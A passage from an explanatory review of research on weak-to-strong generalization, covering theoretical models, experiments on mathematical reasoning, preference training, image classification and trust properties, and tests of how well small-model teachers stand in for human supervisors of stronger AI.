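The figures in the example come from a test on IMDb film reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that converts text into a list of numbers. Among the negative reviews that the rule labeled, the rule got 11% wrong, and the student got 4% wrong in the worst of five runs. Among the positive reviews, where expansion was only about 0.50, the rule got 33% wrong and the student 35%. A tighter version of the theorem gave limits of 5% and 37% on the student's error, so it correctly indicated where the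 student would improve on the labels. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews the rule couldn't label, getting 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones wrong.

A student that only counted words could reproduce the rule exactly by giving weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring everything else, and would then gain nothing. Pretraining matters in this theory because it helps the student recognize which texts are alike. But if a teacher is wrong about a whole subject, it will probably mislabel the paraphrases too, and the student will have no correctly labeled neighbors to learn from.

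Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate expansion, but finding the group of examples with the lowest expansion is computationally intractable. They approximated the lowest expansion by retraining the student on different samples and taking the lowest value. They also needed correct labels to know which weak labels were wrong, and language models to generate suitable paraphrases. This estimate is therefore useful for testing the theory, but not for supervising a model whose answers nobody can grade.

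### Learning from labels barely better than chance

The neighborhood theory assumes that the teacher is right more than half the time on each class. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) proves that a student's accuracy can approach 100% even as its teacher's accuracy approaches 50%.

In their model, each example is a long list of normally distributed random numbers, and the correct label is the sign of one of them. The student's features give a small group of these numbers, including the one that determines the label, more variance than the rest, which represents what pretraining has taught the student to emphasize. The teacher's features emphasize the label-determining number less. The teacher trains on n correct labels and then labels a much larger set of nᵘ examples, where u is greater than 1. With n = 10,000 and u = 1.5, the teacher produces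 a million weak labels. Teacher and student are both linear classifiers that fit every training label exactly with the smallest possible weights.

As n grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if the number of weak labels grows fast enough, and 50% if it doesn't. Averaging gives some intuition for the good outcome. If 10,000 independent voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A single teacher's errors aren't independent, but in this model they spread over many directions, and each has little influence on the student's answer to a new question. The correct signal stays concentrated in one direction that the student's features emphasize. The student therefore predicts well even though it memorizes the wrong labels, which statisticians call benign overfitting.

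The student in this model could represent its teacher exactly. It still outperforms the teacher because it has more parameters than there are labels, so it can fit the labels without copying the teacher.

Wu and Sahai also find cases where the strong model does no better than chance when it trains directly on the teacher's n correct labels. The weak teacher is then essential, because it turns a few correct labels into many poor but useful ones. However, the proof concerns a limit in which all the quantities grow without bound. At any finite size the teacher still does slightly better than guessing, and truly random labels would teach the student nothing. The theorem doesn't give the number of weak labels a real language model would need.

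### Students without pretraining, and the number of things to learn

A student can beat its teacher without pretraining. In a random-feature network, the hidden layer stays at its random starting values and only the output layer is trained. Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025 that a larger network of this kind can outperform the smaller one that supervises it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute this to the student's greater capacity and to early stopping. The larger network can represent finer detail than its teacher, and it learns the consistent pattern in the labels before the teacher's errors. The small network in *From Linear to Nonlinear* also began without pretraining.

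*Discrepancies are Virtue* explains pretraining's role more clearly, using the student's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent adjustments that finetuning has to make. The upper limit on the student's error depends on this number, and Yao and colleagues point out that pretraining improves the limit by reducing the number.

Ordinary linear regression shows why fitting fewer parameters helps. If a model fits k parameters to m labels, independent noise in the labels causes an average error proportional to k/m. With 1,000 labels, a model fitting 10 parameters has one fiftieth as much error from noise as a model fitting 500. A teacher's recurring mistakes don't average out, so a low intrinsic dimension protects better against random errors than against systematic ones.

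### A warm start from pretraining

Yao and colleagues accept that some students can succeed without pretraining, but argue that for language models it is necessary in practice. In their mathematical model, the correct answer depends on a single direction v* in a space with d dimensions:

y = f(v* · x)

The function f has no overall linear or quadratic trend, which makes the direction v* hard to find. The inputs vary most along another direction, v, which represents the main concept that pretraining extracts. The closer v is to v*, the more relevant pretraining is to the task.

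Pretraining in this model is principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most. The student starts at that direction or its opposite, and the weak labels determine which, because the method can't distinguish the two. The student then takes one training step for each weakly labeled example.

A student without pretraining starts at a random direction, whose correlation with v* is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that such a student makes no progress as d grows, even with correct labels, if the number of examples is only proportional to d. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives the known requirement for this kind of training as about d to the power p − 1, where p is at least 3 for functions this hard. With d = 10,000 and p = 3, that is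 on the order of 100 million examples. The task is therefore possible without pretraining if there is enough data, but pretraining makes it practical.

If pretraining puts the student in a region where its correlation with v* is at least τ, the main theorem limits its average squared distance from the truth after T steps. Leaving out terms that vanish as d grows, the limit is

q · (2 − 2τ) + (1 − q) · (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

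The weight q starts at 1 and shrinks with training, so the limit moves from 2 − 2τ toward a floor given by the second bracket. There, δ is the step size, G limits the size of the training steps, φ measures how far the weak labels bias training, and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student toward the truth. The student can improve at first, but the teacher's bias keeps the limit from reaching zero.

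The theorem is weaker than it looks because it doesn't directly compare the student with its teacher. If the teacher is also in the favorable region, the bias φ must fully cancel the pull of the truth there, since weak labels exert no pull on a model that already equals the teacher. φ/μ is therefore at least as large as the teacher's distance from the truth. That makes the floor at least twice the teacher's squared distance, so the theorem can't establish that the student beats the teacher. If the teacher is outside the region, the student does end up closer to the truth, but pretraining had already put it closer before it trained on the weak labels.

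The simulations are more encouraging. With a suitable learning rate, a student that started further from the truth than its teacher finished closer to it. When Yao and colleagues varied the starting point, a student that began with a correlation of 0.1 never overtook the teacher, but students that began at 0.7 or more quickly did. With longer training, those students slowly fell back toward the teacher's level.

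The width of the favorable region is less certain. The proof guarantees a radius of only 0.6° to 6.1° for three example functions. Yao and colleagues report about 50° in simulation, but they had set the correlation between v and v* at 0.65, which corresponds to an angle of 49.5°. The simulation therefore shows that favorable conditions can exist that far from the truth, but not that they hold at every smaller angle. The simulated function, 2 tanh³(z), also rises steadily, so it has the linear trend that the theorem excludes.

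### Following students through pretraining

Yao and colleagues then tested real language models, using 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They froze each checkpoint and trained a linear output layer on labels from a one-billion-parameter model of the same family. They used 4,000 weakly labeled preference comparisons about harmlessness and another 4,000 about helpfulness.

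Students from the earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their teachers. At later checkpoints, student accuracy rose above the teacher's and eventually leveled off with some fluctuation. The pattern was similar in both model families and on both datasets.

This is good evidence that size alone isn't enough. It is less surprising as evidence about weak supervision, because a seven-billion-parameter model near the start of pretraining isn't really stronger than a competent one-billion-parameter teacher. A fairer test of how well the student uses weak labels would track PGR at each checkpoint, since the student's ceiling also rises during pretraining.

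The same problem affects a result about linear probes. Yao and colleagues trained linear probes on correct labels at each checkpoint and compared their accuracy with that of the weakly supervised students. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in student accuracy, while pretraining loss accounted for 26% to 45%. Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four comparisons and practically tied with loss in the other. But a linear probe trained on correct labels is very similar to the strong ceiling for a student that trains only a linear layer, so the correlation may mainly show that students do better when their ceilings are higher.

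### Finding one feature in a familiar subspace

Awano and Suzuki study a student that knows less at the start and must change its internal features during finetuning. The task is to learn a reward, which is a sum of separate parts:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x)

Each part is a skill that depends on one direction θ. Pretraining has given the student the subspace that contains each direction, but not the direction itself. The subspace has s dimensions, far fewer than the d dimensions of the input space. The student has a separate group of neurons for each skill. The teacher is a small network that has learned the target skill well and none of the others.

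The procedure differs from OpenAI's. The student generates its own inputs, almost all of them in the subspace for the target skill, and the teacher scores them. The training algorithm limits extreme scores, transforms the result nonlinearly, and uses it for one training step. Awano and Suzuki prove that a substantial share of the student's target neurons will align with the correct direction after about s^(3/2) examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regardless of the full dimension d. The proof requires the reward for the target skill to be an even function, so x and −x must get the same reward.

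They also prove that the student keeps its features for other skills if those skills have enough neurons relative to the target skill or count for less in the reward. With ordinary finetuning on correct labels, the student can lose these features. The inputs in that comparison come from the whole space, and neurons for similar skills can turn toward the target direction before the target neurons have learned it.

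A simulation with 1,024 input dimensions, a 128-dimensional subspace and two related skills showed both effects. After 10,000 steps with the weak teacher, the target neurons that began with a suitable sign and enough alignment correlated at about 0.95 with the correct direction, and neurons for the other skill still correlated at about 1.0 with theirs. Under ordinary finetuning, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and neurons for the other skill had reached a correlation of about 0.8 with the target direction.

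The difference comes from the inputs the two methods use, not from the labels being weak. Awano and Suzuki note that ordinary finetuning would still need at least on the order of d examples if it used the same nonlinear transformation. Correct labels on the student's own inputs should work at least as well as weak ones. The practical lesson is to ask the teacher about cases relevant to the target skill. Awano and Suzuki interpret OpenAI's generative finetuning as a similar step that concentrates the student on the task, but warn that it could also make the student more likely to lose other skills.

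Awano and Suzuki also use "generalization" in an unusual sense. Their student surpasses its teacher by learning the target skill while keeping other skills that the teacher never had. This result applies only to the first layer of the network, and they acknowledge that fitting the output layer to the weak labels by a standard method would drive the weights for the other skills to zero. The proof doesn't show that the student beats its teacher on the target skill, as OpenAI's students did. The student's error on that skill can't fall below a level set partly by the teacher's own errors.

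Both 2026 theories partly support the 2023 idea that weak labels elicit knowledge. In the model by Yao and colleagues, pretraining has nearly found the right direction, and the weak labels determine its sign and refine it. In Awano and Suzuki's model, the weak labels also teach the student something, because it must find one direction in a space that may have more than a hundred dimensions. Pretraining makes that direction much easier to find. But both theories assume what the student has learned in pretraining and don't derive it from training on text. They show that elicitation could explain weak-to-strong generalization, but don't establish that it explains the GPT-4 results.

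### Errors that more weak labels don't remove

Theories in which the student succeeds usually assume that the teacher's errors are hard to copy, lie near correctly labeled examples, or become negligible when spread over many directions. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov et al., 2025) assumes a lasting bias in the weak labels and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion.

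"A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization" treats the problem as transfer learning, in which a model uses plentiful data from one setting to do well in another. The first setting is the strong model's behavior before alignment, and the second is the behavior people want from it. Nobody has examples of the second, only a weak model's imitation of it. In this framework, both versions of the strong model contain the same hidden "concepts", such as a helpful persona and an unhelpful one, and alignment changes only how often the model uses each.

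Suppose the desired answer to a question is 10, the unaligned strong model tends to answer 4, and the weak teacher tends to answer 12. A student trained on both will settle on some weighted average of 4 and 12. More data makes this average more precise without moving it to 10. The right weighting would give 10, but nobody can choose it without knowing the desired answer.

Label refinement tries to avoid this problem. The strong model reads a question together with some of the weak model's answers, infers what kind of response is wanted, and writes a new answer, which the student then trains on. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this also leaves some error unless the strong model always infers the right concept. If it picks the helpful persona 90% of the time, 10% of the new answers come from the unhelpful one, and the student learns to reproduce that mixture. The remaining error can be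 very small when the weak answers clearly distinguish the concepts, but a strong bias in those answers can lead the strong model to infer the wrong concept.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that would avoid both errors. It identifies the concepts in the strong model, estimates from the weak labels how often each should appear, and matches the two sets. The student can then take the content of its answers from the strong model and their proportions from the weak one. They note that the procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

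A simple version did work for teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona. The researchers sorted the strong model's responses into clusters, chose the cluster most similar to the weak labels, and finetuned the model on it. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. Training directly on the weak labels reduced accuracy, while refinement preserved it but transferred the persona only partly. A persona is an easy case because differences in style are easy to cluster.

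The harder test used the GSM8K math problems. Three small models (a Llama 2, a Mistral and a Gemma), each finetuned on good solutions, supplied the weak labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Somerstep and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo gained no mathematical ability from training on these labels directly. Refinement did better, but not as well as training on solutions written by GPT-4o, which stood in for ideal labels.

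The comparison shows that better labels could have helped, but it doesn't isolate the error described in the theorem or test the idealized procedure. GPT-4o is more capable, so its solutions may have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo something new. GPT-4o also graded the final answers and reasoning against the answer key, and may have favored reasoning that resembled its own.

These limits do not contradict OpenAI's results either. Somerstep and colleagues ask whether the student would reach the desired behavior with unlimited data, but a student that falls short of it can still be much better than its teacher.

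### What happens to the student's confidence

A student can also inherit its teacher's poor sense of how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives a 70% chance, about 70% are true. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on how far teacher and student can differ in this respect. For yes-or-no questions, it amounts to

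|student calibration error − teacher calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

where D is the average KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. A student that imitates its teacher almost perfectly will have almost the same calibration error, whether that is good or bad.

The limit is loose unless the two models are very close. If D is 0.01, their calibration errors can still differ by about 10 percentage points. In the experiments on harmlessness preferences, a GPT-2-Base teacher had a calibration error of 4.2 points, so its student could be far worse calibrated without contradicting the theorem.

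In Yao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, accuracy and calibration could move in opposite directions. More capable students tended to be less well calibrated. Training them for more passes over the weak labels improved their calibration toward the teacher's but lowered their accuracy. GPT-2-XL eventually became less accurate than GPT-2-Base, which had scored 90.95%. Better calibration therefore doesn't show that a student has learned more than its teacher.

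### Which assumptions researchers can check

| Theory | Main assumption | Can researchers check it on a real model? |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring examples | Wrongly labeled examples have correctly labeled neighbors, and the student answers neighbors alike | Partly. Checking consistency needs only paraphrases, but estimating expansion also needs correct labels |
| Benign overfitting | Features follow bell curves, and the teacher's errors spread over many directions | The exact assumptions concern a toy setting |
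| Random features | The student has more capacity and stops training early | Researchers can test early stopping, but the untrained hidden layer belongs to a toy setting |
| Intrinsic dimension | Finetuning needs few independent adjustments | Yes, approximately, by examining the model's features |
| Warm start | Pretraining finds a direction close to the truth | Probes can test for useful features if correct labels exist, but the single direction is a toy assumption |
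| Feature elicitation | The student knows the right subspace and has separate neurons for each skill | Researchers can test whether other skills survive, but the exact structure is a toy assumption |
| Transfer learning | The strong model already contains the desired behavior as a distinct concept | Sometimes, as with personas. It is much harder for mathematical reasoning |
| Calibration | The student's predictions stay close to the teacher's | Yes, without correct labels. Measuring the teacher's calibration does require them |

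## From yes-or-no labels to reasoning, preferences and images

In OpenAI's language tasks, the student only had to judge whether a given answer was right. An assistant has to write its own answers, so most of the 2023 procedure has to change.

In reasoning tasks, the weak label is a text, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem. The text can be partly right: it may reach the correct answer through a false step, or go wrong only in the last line. A student finetuned on such texts learns to predict every word, so it also learns the teacher's style and mistakes. The confidence loss doesn't easily extend to written answers, so researchers have mostly filtered the texts instead. Filtering requires a way to judge quality without knowing the right answer.

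Researchers must also choose how to define the ceiling. A strong model finetuned on correct solutions may score lower than the same model after reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and PGR depends on which one they use. Requests such as "help me write a letter to my landlord" have no correct answer to train on, and some researchers report no ceiling for such tasks.

### Mathematics solutions as weak labels

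In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu used three small teachers (Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b) to supervise Llama2-70b. Each teacher learned from correct solutions to half the training problems, then wrote solutions to the other half. The problems came from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

Naive finetuning did badly. On GSM8K, Gemma-2b solved 25.2% of the test problems, its student solved 29.0% and the ceiling model solved about 72%, so the PGR was 8%. With the other two teachers, the PGR was 22% and 15%. On MATH, Gemma-2b's student solved 50 of the 500 test problems, eight fewer than its teacher. The ceiling model solved only 31 more than the teacher, so the PGR was −26%.

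Yang and colleagues then filtered the solutions by agreement.

1. They showed the untrained student four of the teacher's solutions as examples and had it solve the training problems itself.
2. They kept only the problems on which student and teacher reached the same final answer.
3. They finetuned the student on the remaining solutions, using the teacher's, the student's own or both.

Two models working separately are less likely to reach the same wrong answer than the same right one. With Llama2-7b as the teacher, about 90% of the solutions kept on GSM8K had the correct final answer. In a sample, however, GPT-4o marked every step correct in only 73% of the teacher's solutions and 77% of the student's. On MATH, only 46% of the matching answers were correct.

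After one or two rounds, the best students reached a PGR of 71% to 79% on GSM8K, but most of this did not come from training on the teacher's solutions. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, showing the student four weak solutions raised its accuracy to 56.5%, a PGR of 67%. Finetuning on the student's own filtered solutions raised accuracy to 60.1%, while finetuning on the teacher's filtered solutions reached only 45.0%. The teacher mainly showed the student what a solution should look like and helped to check the student's answers. This supports the idea that weak supervision elicits existing ability, though the student learns largely from its own solutions.

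A further stage used the teacher's mistakes. The improved student solved each problem ten times, and Yang and colleagues treated an answer as correct if at least six attempts agreed on it. They paired the teacher's solution with one of the student's so that one was judged correct and the other incorrect. In one problem, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The teacher overlooked "twice" and answered 15, so its solution became the bad example and a student solution with the answer 25 became the good one. The researchers then trained the student on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

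DPO raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.6 to 8.5 points. On MATH it lowered accuracy with all three teachers, though a variant called ORPO raised it by 1 to 2.2 points. When both solutions in each pair came from the student, DPO did not improve GSM8K accuracy, which is reasonable evidence that the teacher's errors were useful. On the hardest MATH problems, the ORPO students did better than the "ceiling" model, which was finetuned on correct solutions, so that model's accuracy is not an upper limit.

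Yang and colleagues also tried a harder pairing, in which Llama3-8b-instruct supervised Llama3-70b on the OlympicArena science and mathematics questions. The teacher answered 37 of 313 test questions correctly, the naive student 39 and the student trained by the full method 49. The result is encouraging, but a gain of ten questions over the naive student is too small to be strong evidence.

### Long reasoning traces, including wrong ones

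Newer reasoning models write out a long chain of steps, called a trace, before they answer. Developers usually teach them to do this with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with known answers, which takes a lot of computing. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a strong model could instead learn to reason by imitating traces from a much smaller model already trained with RL. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the teachers had between 0.5 and 14 billion. The training problems came from the MATH dataset.

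Yuan and colleagues used the PGR formula but set the ceiling to the performance of the same student trained with RL. They call this metric reasoning gap recovered (RGR).

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter student on 500 MATH test problems. The last column gives the student's gain over its own score before training, as a share of the gain from RL.

| Training | Teacher score | Student score | RGR | Share of RL's improvement |
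|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.2 | – | 0% |
| 0.5B teacher, all traces | 32.2 | 52.0 | 41% | −41% |
| 0.5B teacher, correct traces only | 32.2 | 69.2 | 77% | 45% |
| 1.5B teacher, all traces | 59.0 | 71.2 | 58% | 55% |
| 1.5B teacher, correct traces only | 59.0 | 79.0 | 94% | 94% |
| RL | – | 80.2 | 100% | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports a recovery of close to 94%, but this figure requires using the true answers to discard the teacher's failed attempts. A supervisor without those answers would get 58%. With the smallest teacher and no filtering, training made the student worse by 8.2 points, but RGR was +41% because the student started so far ahead of its teacher. PGR had the same flaw on OpenAI's chess puzzles.

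RGR can also go far above 100%. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on all the traces of a 14-billion-parameter teacher scored 83.6% on MATH, 3 points above its teacher. The RL-trained version scored only 1.6 points above the teacher, so RGR was 187.5%.

Traces that ended in a wrong answer did help students. Yuan and colleagues trained some students only on such traces and compared average scores on five mathematics and science tests.

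| Student and teacher | Untrained | Wrong traces only | All traces | Correct traces only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 30.7 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 50.8 |
| 14B student, 7B teacher | 35.9 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| 32B student, 14B teacher | 38.9 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |

Students trained on wrong traces gained 13 to 17 points, but those trained on correct traces gained 3 to 7 points more in every pairing. The paper's claim that correctness "is not essential" is fair if it means that training on wrong traces is better than no training.

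One of their examples suggests why. Asked for the last digit of the number of certain sequences of sets, the teacher correctly reduced the problem to the sum 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰. It then took the last digit of 5¹⁰ to be 0 instead of 5, so its answer was wrong. A student that imitates this trace learns to break the problem into steps and work through them, and a stronger model can do the arithmetic itself. Consistent with this, the 7-billion-parameter student learned more from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher than from a 32-billion-parameter model that had not been through RL, scoring 71.2% on MATH with the first teacher and 67.2% with the second.

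The teachers' RL training also used MATH problems, probably the same ones for which they later wrote traces. In the 2023 design, the teacher labels only examples it has not seen. Teachers are likely to write better traces for familiar problems than for new ones, so even the unfiltered results may be somewhat inflated.

### Using a teacher's change as the reward

Open-ended requests have no final answers to compare. One alternative is to look at how alignment training changed the weak teacher. If the training made a response more likely, the teacher has presumably learned to favor it. The implicit reward expresses this as

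r(x, y) = β · log(P_after(y | x) ÷ P_before(y | x))

where P is the teacher's probability of giving response y to prompt x, before or after alignment, and β sets the scale. This is the same kind of score that a reward model assigns, and DPO relies on this relationship to do without a separate reward model.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the implicit reward to write better training examples. The method, called ConG, has four steps.

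1. Align a small model with DPO and keep the versions from before and after.
2. Write a response to each prompt by contrastive decoding, which chooses each token by comparing the two versions.
3. Finetune the strong model on these responses.
4. Sample a new response from the finetuned strong model, pair it with the contrastive response to the same prompt, and run DPO with the contrastive response as the better one.

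In step 2, each candidate token gets the score

(1 − α) · log(P_after ÷ P_before) + α · log P_after

Suppose alignment lowered the probability of one token from 50% to 40% and raised that of another from 10% to 30%. Ordinary decoding would pick the first token because it is still more likely. With α = 0.5, the first token scores −0.57 and the second −0.05, so contrastive decoding picks the second. The method ignores tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, since a rare token could otherwise be chosen just because its probability had risen from almost nothing.

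The teachers had 3 billion parameters and the students 7 or 8 billion. On two sets of instructions, AlpacaEval2 and Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judged whether a model's response was better than one that GPT-4 had written. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons won, including scores corrected for length or style.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B student | Llama3-8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
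| Finetuning on the aligned teacher's ordinary responses | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| 2023 confidence loss, adapted to text | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| ConG, finetuning only | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| ConG, with DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

These are large improvements. The ranking of methods stayed the same when GPT-5 or human raters replaced GPT-4 as the judge, though the humans rated only a tenth of the responses. ConG also did little harm to other abilities. The Qwen student's GSM8K score fell by 0.2 points, compared with 5.2 points after ordinary weak finetuning. Gains were larger when teacher and student were closer in size, as in OpenAI's chess experiment.

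But the supervision was not very weak. In step 1, the researchers aligned the teacher using an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which picked the best and worst of five responses. That model is larger than the teacher and about as large as the students, and the teacher passed its preferences on to the student. The aligned Qwen teacher also scored 37.8, slightly above the student's 35.2 before training.

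Step 4 is also questionable because it always treats the weak teacher's contrastive response as better than the strong model's own. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the student's responses score no higher on average by the teacher's implicit reward. But a better response could still score badly if that reward doesn't capture what makes it better. The confidence loss lets a student keep its own answer when it disagrees with its teacher, whereas this step trains it to favor the teacher's response. That may work well when the teacher is good and the gap between the two models is small, but it is worrying in a method meant for supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

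*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the implicit reward more directly, training the strong model so that its probabilities shift in the same way as the weak model's did during alignment. If alignment made the weak model less likely to refuse bluntly and more likely to refuse politely, the strong model learns a corresponding shift. The example responses don't have to be good, because the label is the size and direction of the shift. The method still worked on responses that human raters had rejected. It did poorly in the ConG comparison, scoring 25.6 with Qwen and 18.1 with Llama, but the ConG researchers had replaced its outside data with the weak model's own responses, which they acknowledge lowers its performance. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

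In *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), the teachers and the student train each other. Up to three teachers of 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter student learns from the answer to which it gives the highest average probability per token. Lyu and colleagues pair that answer with a bad one from a copy of the student that they deliberately trained to behave badly. The teachers in turn learn from the student's good answers, and the process repeats. The teachers and the student both improved on public datasets about helpful and harmless responses, and adding teachers helped. This selection method has the same weakness as the confidence loss, since a mistake to which the student already gives a high probability will pass. PGR also fits this design poorly, because its zero point is the teacher's score, which changes from round to round.

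None of this shows that researchers have overcome the poor reward-modeling result of 2023, when PGR was usually about 10%. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately a strong reward model predicted which of two responses people preferred. ConG measures how often a judge likes the strong model's responses, and it reports neither a ceiling nor a PGR. A model can write more appealing responses without becoming better at judging them. Researchers could make a closer comparison by using the implicit reward defined by the student's change during training. They could test how well that reward predicts human preferences, and do the same for a student trained on correct preference labels.

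### Images

Image classification uses fixed labels, as the 2023 experiments did, so the original method carries over easily. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it on more networks and datasets than OpenAI, which had run a single ImageNet experiment. They also introduced the adaptive loss that did worse than naive finetuning in Hao Lang's later comparison on language tasks.

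The idea was to let the weight α in the confidence loss vary from image to image, so that the student would rely on its own answer when it was confident. The published formula appears to do the reverse. If the student gives probability p_s to its own top choice and p_t to the teacher's, the formula simplifies to

weight on the student's answer = p_t ÷ (p_t + p_s)

When student and teacher agree, the weight is 50%. If the student is 90% sure of its own answer and gives the teacher's only 5%, the weight falls to about 5%, and the student trains almost entirely on the teacher's label, which it confidently rejects. The experiments' code may differ from the printed formula, but a loss that followed the formula would favor the teacher's label at the wrong times.

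Guo and colleagues reported accuracy instead of PGR, but PGR can be calculated from their figures. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 teacher with 80.4% accuracy supervised a pretrained ViT-B student. The student reached 82.5% with their method and 83.5% when trained on correct labels, so PGR was about 68%. PGR was 62% when the student simply imitated the teacher's probabilities and 64% with the 2023 confidence loss. The three methods differed by only 0.2 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred categories, a MobileNet-V2 teacher with 66.9% accuracy supervised a ResNet50 student. The student reached 74.7%, compared with 80.4% when trained on correct labels, so PGR was about 58%.

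This is good evidence that the basic effect extends across image networks. The paper's stronger claim, that its students surpass models finetuned on the whole dataset, holds only for students trained on both the correct labels and the teacher's, which isn't weak supervision. On ImageNet, adding the teacher's predictions to the correct labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 83.9%, which is a useful result for training image models.

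### Fairness, robustness and privacy

A supervisor may care about more than accuracy. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, asked whether a strong model also picks up desirable properties from a weak one. They used Pythia models with 14 million parameters as teachers and 410 million as students, and tested four properties:

- fairness, measured by how much more often a model predicts a high income for one sex than for the other;
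- robustness to unfamiliar style, such as film reviews with Shakespearean wording;
- robustness to adversarial changes, which someone has made to a text in order to fool the model;
- privacy, measured by how much of a set of company emails an attacker can extract from the model.

They replaced PGR with an ordering test. A property counts as generalizing from weak to strong if the student outperforms its teacher and the ceiling model outperforms the student. They ran the test with ordinary training, with extra training for the property in the teacher only, and with that extra training in both the teacher and the student.

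| Extra training for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar style | Adversarial changes | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Teacher and student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, which looks the most successful, the student was trained for the property directly, so its improvement can't be credited to the weak labels without a comparison in which only the student gets the extra training. The middle row is the better test of whether a property passes from teacher to student. Only robustness to unfamiliar style transferred there, with accuracy of 72% for the teacher and 75% for the student. The teacher's extra training may have contributed little to this gain, because the student also beat its teacher when neither model had extra training.

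The ordering test can miss partial success. Extra training raised the teacher's accuracy on adversarial texts from 71% to 78%. Its student also became more robust but failed the test because it did not overtake the teacher. The adversarial advantage in the last row disappeared when Pawelczyk and colleagues used a 70-million-parameter teacher.

Privacy could not have passed the test because larger models memorize more of their training data. The ceiling model was therefore no more private than the small teacher, which left no gap to recover. When only the teacher was trained for privacy, the attack recovered 14% of the text from the teacher and 44% from the student. Training the student for privacy as well reduced its figure to 26%. The student had memorized its own training data, and the teacher's careful behavior on other data did not prevent this.

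## Tests of the analogy with humans supervising stronger AI

In nearly all of these experiments, a small model took the place of a human supervisor. Whether the results carry over to people supervising very capable AI depends on how similar the two situations are. Burns and colleagues named two differences, imitation saliency and pretraining leakage, and ran small experiments on both. Later researchers changed other parts of the setup.

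### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues kept the accuracy of the weak labels fixed and varied only the type of error, to test how much it matters whether a student can easily copy its supervisor's mistakes.

They first used the internal features of an intermediate-size model to represent each SciQ question as a list of numbers. The student was a linear classifier that could use every number. Each weak supervisor was the same kind of classifier but used only the first part of the list, so the student could reproduce it exactly by ignoring the rest. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000.

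Students trained on these labels were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, which means they had learned many of the supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues then made new labels by flipping correct answers at random until the labels were only as accurate as the first set. Students trained on the new labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

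If 70% of the labels are accurate and the errors are random, about 70% are right for every kind of question, so a student with enough examples can learn the right answer to each kind. A real supervisor with the same overall accuracy might be right about nearly all chemistry questions and wrong about most genetics questions. The student then sees mostly wrong labels on genetics and learns the supervisor's mistakes.

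In a mixed version, the researchers randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that the student could copy. The student removed this noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues took the original language tasks and added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's answer and asked for the student's own. The student could then copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with naive finetuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The 4.6% figure has a margin of error of more than 10 points, although the loss still helped noticeably on several datasets.

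Nobody expects human errors to be that easy to copy, but the test shows how much the 2023 results depended on students imitating their teachers' errors poorly. In those results, larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller students did. EleutherAI suggests that although the teacher's flawed rule fits the weak labels better than the truth does, pretraining gives the student a strong prior toward the truth, which a limited amount of finetuning doesn't overcome.

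That prior may be weaker when the supervisor is human. Little in a large model's training teaches it to predict a much smaller model's errors, but it has trained on an enormous amount of text written by people. Predicting that text well requires modeling people's common misconceptions and political loyalties. A larger model will probably predict human errors better, so the encouraging trend with size could reverse.

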